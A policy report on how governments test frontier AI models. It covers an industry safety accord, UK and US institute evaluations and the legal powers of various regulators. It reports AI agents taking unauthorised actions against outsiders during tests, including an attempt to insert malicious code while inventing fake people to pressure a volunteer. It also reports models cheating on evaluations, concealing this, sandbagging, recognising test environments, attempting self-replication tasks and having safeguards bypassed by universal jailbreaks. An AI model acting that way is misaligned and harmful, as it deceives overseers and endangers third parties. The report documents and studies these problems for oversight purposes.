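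On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), gives its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

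- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

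The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers involves a government inspector, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

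A few days later the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), the task force plans to let industry lead on safety while it assesses how adversaries misuse AI and helps to shape standards. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, expects the task force to offer voluntary guidance to a self-regulatory organisation and to consider whether the government needs powers over that organisation. The government has not announced a programme for monitoring whether the six companies keep their commitments.

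Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions open. One of those questions should be who checks the companies. Basu notes that, on the afternoon of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do its job perfectly and still have no effect if executives ignore it. An external auditor might have caught this, but the company would presumably choose and pay the auditor.

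### Research centres as assessors

Federally funded research centres avoid the problems that come with taking developers' money. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using them to fix a weakness in EO 14409, the June 2026 order that set up a classified assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

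Liu wants the Defense Department to name research centres as third-party assessors. The candidates are a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cyber-security and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services under an existing federal programme. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to frontier models, because the order contains none.

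The proposal would add time and cost to a review that gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. The centres are independent of industry, which is valuable, but those contracts limit their independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that told the NSA it was wrong would be criticising part of its main customer. The agencies would also still need staff who could follow a technical disagreement between the NSA and an assessor and decide who was right.

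### A chemistry test from Scale AI

CAISSI has already tried sharing the work of building a test. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that older tests mostly ask for something openly harmful, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

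Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

This was a joint research agreement, not an ordinary purchase, but the work was divided much as it would be under a contract. The government chose chemistry, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could repeat this in any field the government cares about, but that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

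That analysis is difficult because whether a model that scores 67 percent could help a novice make a weapon depends on which questions it got right and which steps in making the weapon are hardest in practice. Someone also has to check the test. Scale works for private companies as well as governments, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. This doesn't mean the test is biased, but a government that couldn't examine the questions and rerun the models would have to trust Scale's results.

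### What a government can buy

A government can buy test questions, software, computing power and extra testers for a busy month. It can also pay a research centre to look for errors in an agency's methods. The Council on Foreign Relations essay suggests letting developers fund shared testing equipment, but no part of the process that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. This seems a sensible limit on industry funding, since developers would find it much harder to bias a shared computer cluster than a definition.

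Public employees need to choose which dangers to test for, because that choice depends partly on secret intelligence and on how much risk the public should bear. They also need to repeat a sample of outside tests, decide whether the evidence justifies blocking a model, and defend that decision before a legislature or a court. Contractors can advise on all of this, but voters can't remove them, and a company that loses money because of a decision will want to challenge the official who made it.

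The public team could be much smaller than the outside workforce it supervises, but its members would have to keep testing models themselves. Someone who only reads other people's reports will gradually lose the ability to notice a bad one, especially when methods change every few months. American aviation regulators face the same difficulty because they let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying their employers' aircraft.

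How much a government can leave to outsiders also depends on its strategy. A government that wants to race could rely heavily on research centres, which already do secret work for the military. Under a pause, an industry-funded body would have to enforce a halt against its own funders, which it might manage for a few months but probably not for years. In an agreement between rivals, neither state would have much reason to trust an evaluator funded by the other side's companies.

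## What do government testers do, and what have they found?

A government team that supervises outside evaluators has to test models itself, and teams in Britain and the United States already do. They give a model tasks that would cause real-world harm, in an environment meant to contain that harm, and record how far it gets. Most public knowledge of this work comes from UK AISI, which studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The American centre has published less, and mostly about Chinese models.

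### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the testing dates as 10 to 13 November. The institute depends on voluntary agreements with the major developers for access to their models, Shepparton News reports, and OpenAI supplied a pre-release version.

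The testers also had to choose which threat to test for. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute's cyber team started by adapting public "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text. These are simpler than real attacks and leave out most of what a defender would do. The team now first describes how AI could cause damage, then builds a cyber range based on that threat: a whole simulated network that a model must work through on its own. For Zero Energy, the threat was a model that could break into a well-defended company without human help.

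Building the Zero Energy range took five months, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a successful attack would be one that they hadn't intended. A failure would have been hard to interpret, however, because nobody could be sure that a way in existed.

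Testers have to try to get the most out of a model because an attacker would. They write its instructions, give it tools, and set a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. On Zero Energy, the testers gave GPT-6.2 Astra an objective and no hints about how to reach it. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

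A model's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For its biology and chemistry questions, the institute uses people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38 percent and 48 percent respectively. For Zero Energy, it used OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. The result therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at this than Sol, but not how it compares with a skilled human team. Thesis9 also points out that some news coverage compared building the test, which took five months, with passing it, which took Astra just over five hours in its fastest run.

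Scoring a range is fairly simple, because the model either gains administrative control of the company's research systems or it doesn't. Laboratory protocols are harder to score. AI graders mark them out of ten, and a mark below five means an essential component is missing. To check the marks, the institute has had selected protocols tried in a real laboratory. For every capability evaluation the institute publishes, staff also read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated.

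Finally, the testers report what they found. The institute works with developers to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. A score of 12 out of 12 is of little use to a minister, who needs to know who is in danger and what they should do about it. In this case the NCSC supplied some of that by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The AI Security Institute's public account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

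### Why the terms of access matter

If testers see a model before release, their findings can affect the launch. OpenAI told The Guardian that after the institute tested the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber-security help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. It's unclear how much of this was due to the institute, since OpenAI already considered the model dangerous.

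With the safeguards on, a test would mostly measure how often the model refuses requests. Only the developer can switch the safeguards off, so a government can't test the model without them through an ordinary subscription.

Tests without safeguards show roughly what a determined expert could get out of the public version of a model, because safeguards can fail. The institute has found a "universal jailbreak" for every system whose safeguards it had tested by late 2025. This is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute warns that results from tests without safeguards don't reflect public use, and testers need a separate test to measure how much work it would take to get past the safeguards.

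Testing in this way is also dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which its testers ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber filters off and access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases it was narrowly avoided.

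Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The behaviour started on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when it saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped everything within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it admits that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Zero Energy ran later in the year without internet access.

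This incident is some evidence against the claim that testing can do little harm. The institute is probably the most experienced government tester in the world, and it still exposed strangers to a deceptive AI agent. A new institute in a country with fewer security staff could cause more harm.

### How fast the cyber ranges fell

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had, for the first time, completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag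 challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
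| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, small differences mean little. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, and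 the two Astra models, which succeeded in every completed run.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute was most struck that both models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges.

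Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real company in important ways. It had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The builders had to turn off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. The models had no passwords, but they started much like an attacker who was already inside the network.

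That mistake matters most for judging whether a model could break in from outside, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and made no progress. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget or a human helper might improve them. This seems right about the models' underlying skill, but an attack that succeeds when nobody is watching could well fail against a team that notices it early.

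### Biology, safeguards and loss of control

Most of UK AISI's other published findings are in the Trends Report, which covers models released up to October 2025. In biology, models overtook experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in 2024. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the experts scored about 44 percent and the best models a little over 80 percent.

A model that can answer questions may not help someone do something dangerous, so the institute also runs studies of "uplift", which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. When it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those using only the internet. The true figure is probably between 2.8 and 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this doesn't mean that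 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If, hypothetically, 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about 54 percent with a model.

This is stronger evidence of danger than an exam score, although carrying out a feasible protocol is still hard. In internal studies that the institute describes only briefly, novices with a model also managed difficult tasks in a real laboratory. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

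Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. The institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second. Simple, widely known tricks still worked on other recent models. The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, which suggests that making a model more capable doesn't in itself improve its safeguards and that developers have to work on them separately.

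The institute also tests for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to copying itself to other computers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of setting up and maintaining a copy. Models could also deliberately underperform on a test when told to, which researchers call sandbagging, but the institute had not caught one doing so without being told to. But in September 2026 the institute reported an evaluation, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

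### What the American centre has published

The American centre began joint tests with Britain in late 2024, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. The o1 report, by US AISI (2024), describes how the testers ran the model, what the runs cost, how they reviewed transcripts and how they expressed uncertainty, so readers can judge the methods as well as the results.

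Since then, the American centre's main public evaluations have been of Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and raised concerns about censorship. It later judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

The fullest published assessment covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026 and placed about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, the centre used a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

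p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a software test that the centre built and kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, and a developer can choose which results to advertise. The centre committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick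 the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

These are good precautions, but the centre still decided what went into the set, and an American agency has some interest in finding that America is ahead. Britain's testers offer a partial check, having found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model matched the cyber abilities of frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a somewhat smaller gap on a narrower set of skills. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre also published a finding inconvenient for American companies, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven tests.

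In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks. They called the assessment preliminary. CAISI notes that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single set of 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks covering more skills.

People sometimes credit the American centre with "more than 40" evaluations. It is unclear from the public record whether all of these were complete, but the figure can hardly be a count of published reports. The two joint tests of 2024 and the four assessments of Chinese models described here total six, and NIST's list of the centre's news by mid-2026 also includes research agreements and guidance, which are not evaluations. Unpublished tests may be very useful to officials, especially if they concern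 weapons, but outsiders can't tell how thorough they were or whether anyone acted on them. A halt to American publication makes this even harder to judge.

NIST has also launched a more general testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation. Announced in July, it provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The DeepSeek results show why such data is valuable. Grading answers also costs much less than building a cyber range, but it can't show whether a model would complete a long attack in which each step depends on the last.

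### Where the tests fall short

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. One model, given a task that the testers had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The institute published this a week before its security team caught agents acting against outsiders, so it had some warning.

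Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, a problem that seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can guard against this by reading transcripts, but that takes time.

Sandbagging would have the opposite effect and is more worrying, because it could hide a dangerous ability. To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, and models are getting good at this. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the research schedule. The institute's methods for detecting sandbagging were less accurate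 on a larger model doing a more complex task than on small models.

The testers may also know less than the model they are testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that oversight depends on an overseer who can independently evaluate the system, and that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't help if the overseer can't do that. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's reading of six cases. UK AISI's results give it some support. Models it tested beat the experts who set the human baseline in biology, and the Astra models did original security research that a reviewer then had to follow. Testers can still check whether a model gained control of a network, even if they couldn't have done so themselves, but judging whether a model's safety research is sound would be much harder because there is no such clear sign of success.

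Testers also have little time. The four days of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra left room for at most two consecutive runs of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run many copies in parallel, but they can't easily find a flaw in the range, fix it and start again. A longer window might have let them correct the configuration error in Zero Energy. Limits on computing power can also make results misleading. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing power a model may use changes its measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move.

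Government testers, like outside evaluators, depend on developers' goodwill for access. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not. Developers have mostly cooperated with the two leading institutes so far. But a company that expected a damaging result would have more reason to refuse, and a government would most want to see that company's model.

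Even good test results soon go out of date. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber performance within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have slightly more than doubled in the five months it took to build the Zero Energy range. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

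For these reasons, a test can show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe. UK AISI accepted this as early as 2024, when it stated that evaluations could not give confident assurance of a system's safety (cited in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*). This makes tests more useful for finding out whether a rival's model poses a threat than for deciding when a pause can end, which requires evidence of safety.

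### What did government tests add to the developers' own?

Government testers added less to what was known about the Astra models than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold. In September, the private evaluator Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on hard tasks involving real software and hardware had risen from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. OpenAI then rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in its safety report on 17 November. UK AISI's result two weeks later supported that published rating.

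The British confirmation was still useful because it gave ministers and network defenders a reason to take the rating seriously that didn't depend on trusting OpenAI. A company might exaggerate its model's powers to impress customers, and an evaluator that relies on the company's cooperation isn't an ideal judge either. The institute can also test other companies' models on the range it used. It has done this with The Last Ones, which allowed a direct comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, but not yet with Zero Energy.

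Government tests added more where developers had missed a problem or had a reason not to look for one. The universal jailbreaks are the clearest case. Developers had released or prepared these systems with safeguards they considered adequate, but the institute's staff bypassed them every time. Governments can also check whether a fix works, as American testers did with a revised Anthropic safeguard in 2026. In the DeepSeek evaluation, private tests corrected the company's flattering claims, which were based on public tests. UK AISI's account of its July incident documented deceptive behaviour by Anthropic's model that the institute had never seen before, though the account somewhat damaged the institute's own reputation.

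None of these published results shows government testers finding a dangerous capability that the developer had denied. Such a finding would be the strongest argument for employing them. It may have happened in private, or it may be rare because the leading developers currently test for the same dangers and publish alarming results themselves. A developer under more commercial pressure might not do this, and a government would then need testers who already had experience.

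## Which governments have this expertise, and with what staff and powers?

Britain probably has the strongest team of government testers, and the EU has the strongest legal powers over developers. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, but the US government gives its testing centre very little money. No government clearly combines a large technical team with early access to models and the power to act on what the testers find.

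### Staff and money

In October, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that UK AISI's technical team had over a hundred experts. The institute also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, so its total headcount should be higher. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, gives a total of roughly 100 employees. Either the institute has grown since May or one of the counts is imprecise.

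Its American counterpart, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November Associated Press story on ABC News (2026), puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget. Winter and Bullock wrote in April that Britain has given its institute roughly ten times as much as the American one gets.

The Associated Press's eightfold ratio and Winter and Bullock's tenfold ratio may come from dividing the same British funding by different periods. At the exchange rate The Star uses, about $1.33 to the pound, an eightfold gap implies a British budget of £60 million a year and a tenfold gap implies £75 million. The Star reports that the British government has backed the institute with £360 million, which would be £60 million a year over six years or £72 million a year over five. Comparing the £360 million total with a single year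 of American funding would be misleading, because it makes the gap look almost fiftyfold.

The gap is likely to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over three years and added to a budget of £60 million, the new money would give Britain about 13 times the American figure.

Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Paying a hundred technical staff the maximum would cost £14.5 million, roughly a quarter of a £60 million budget, leaving the rest for computing, contractors and building tests. The same hundred people would cost the American centre $19.5 million, nearly twice its entire budget. The $50–100 million a year that the America First Policy Institute wants for the centre would bring its budget to around the British level.

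Headcounts are a poor way to compare the EU and China. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it needs lawyers and policy staff as well as people who can test models. China spreads the work across regulators, state research institutes and universities.

### Access to models and the power to act

| Body | How it gets models | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Tell the developer, advise ministers, publish |
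| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements | Advise; other parts of the government hold the legal powers |
| EU AI Office | Legal right to demand access | Require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, seek fines |
| China's regulators | Compulsory review of many public services before launch | Refuse approval |
| Japan's institute | Voluntary agreements | Advise; separate purchasing rules bind firms that sell to the government |
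| Canada's institute | Voluntary agreements | Advise |
| Singapore's institute | No general legal right | Advise and publish testing methods |

Any of these bodies can also download an open-weight model and test it without asking permission. The access column matters for closed models, which include most of the best models.

UK AISI has had better access to frontier models than any other government body outside the United States. According to The Star, it was the only one to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. But the companies could withdraw that access at any time. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, a long time in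 a field where its testing of GPT-6.2 Astra took four. The interruption came from another government rather than from a dispute with the developers, and Britain had no legal means of defending its access.

British MPs want to change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

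A statute would help, but its reach would be limited because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to inspect a training run in Texas. If the US government told companies not to share a model that British law required them to share, most would probably obey the US government.

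The EU has the most extensive legal powers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Under Articles 91 to 93, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and get access to a model to test it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

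Schwab and colleagues describe these as powers to supervise a model once it is on the market. The EU can therefore compel a company to hand over a model that people are already using, while UK AISI can see a model earlier but has no right to it. Earlier access matters much more for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once it is released.

The Act also leaves most testing to the developers and does not require them to use outside testers. Its detailed Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. The Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, which suggests it can't yet run all the tests it could legally order. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

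Narayan's speech compares the need for AI expertise in government to Britain's need for factory inspectors in 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so it created an inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concludes that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. This is a good argument for UK AISI, which has about 100 experts, but the 1833 Act also gave inspectors a right to enter the mills, and UK AISI has no equivalent right.

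CAISI has no regulatory powers either, but the US government has a great deal of leverage over developers. The September request worked without any new law, and in June export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. A bad result from CAISI could therefore have serious consequences for a company, but someone outside the centre would decide what they were, possibly using powers that Congress created for other purposes.

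Chinese regulators have clearer authority over release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. These reviews mostly check for forbidden content, which takes different skills from testing whether a model can break into a network. Much of the public work on frontier risks comes from outside these regulators. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, helped lead the World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment. Contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and from developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this expertise reaches the officials who approve models.

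### What twenty middle powers have built

Most governments are in Britain's position or a weaker one. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions with no frontier developer but some influence over how companies sell and use the models. The twenty include the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya.

The researchers searched for every law, guideline, strategy and draft bill on general-purpose AI that these jurisdictions had published by 30 July 2026, and found 101 that met their criteria. They read the original texts and sorted the relevant provisions into four groups: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a gap only after completing a set search procedure, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

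Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI: the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Only one of these bodies, the EU AI Office, can act on what it finds.

The rules on evaluation show the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, only six of them in binding law. Ninety provide for companies or other organisations to assess themselves. Thirty allow for an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. Most specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing it. Uplift studies appear in only two documents in the collection, the EU's Code of Practice and UK AISI's 2024 account of its methods.

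South Korea is the hardest case to classify. Its 2025 framework law puts binding duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that use their models. Schwab and colleagues count one of these duties as a binding evaluation requirement that applies to developers, but they also write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a requirement. The breadth of the Korean category may explain the inconsistency. Either way, Korea's safety institute has no enforcement powers of its own.

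A government can also have more influence than its formal powers give it. Japan's 2026 rules on buying generative AI require suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major change to the model. The rules bind only firms that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Canada's voluntary code, by contrast, has little force, according to a Canadian expert, because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. The Canadian government is expanding its institute, and the national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, but the same expert didn't expect general regulation to follow.

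Singapore has put more effort into methods. Its voluntary AI Verify toolkit lists specific attacks to try on a model, and its government has committed to testing frontier models itself.

The study leaves out defence and national security, where some governments may do their most serious testing. It records what a body is legally allowed to do, but not whether it has the staff or money to do it. Some of the ten institutes without powers may also have very few testers.

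Schwab and colleagues describe a common pattern in which governments build capacity first and defer obligations. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly this order, so it isn't necessarily a failure. But a government might also found an institute because that is cheaper and less controversial than regulating. The two motives can be told apart only by whether powers eventually follow. Britain's institute is three years old, and MPs are still listing powers it lacks.

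### Why hiring is hard

Many UK AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The Star. For someone earning $2 million a year, moving to the institute's ordinary maximum salary would mean a pay cut of about 90 percent.

Having to sell shares can cost a recruit even more. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. Even after allowing for the shares issued to later investors, Hogarth gave up an enormous gain, and a government can't compensate people for losses like that even if it raises salaries.

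Slow hiring does separate damage. Suppose that an institute has 100 posts, that people stay for two years and that it takes four months to replace each one. The share of posts standing empty at any time is the replacement time divided by the replacement time plus the length of stay:

4 / (4 + 24) ≈ 14 percent

If replacing someone takes nine months, the share rises to 27 percent. Persuading people to stay four years would lower it to about 16 percent. In this made-up case, hiring faster lowers the share slightly more than keeping everyone twice as long, and it doesn't require competing on pay.

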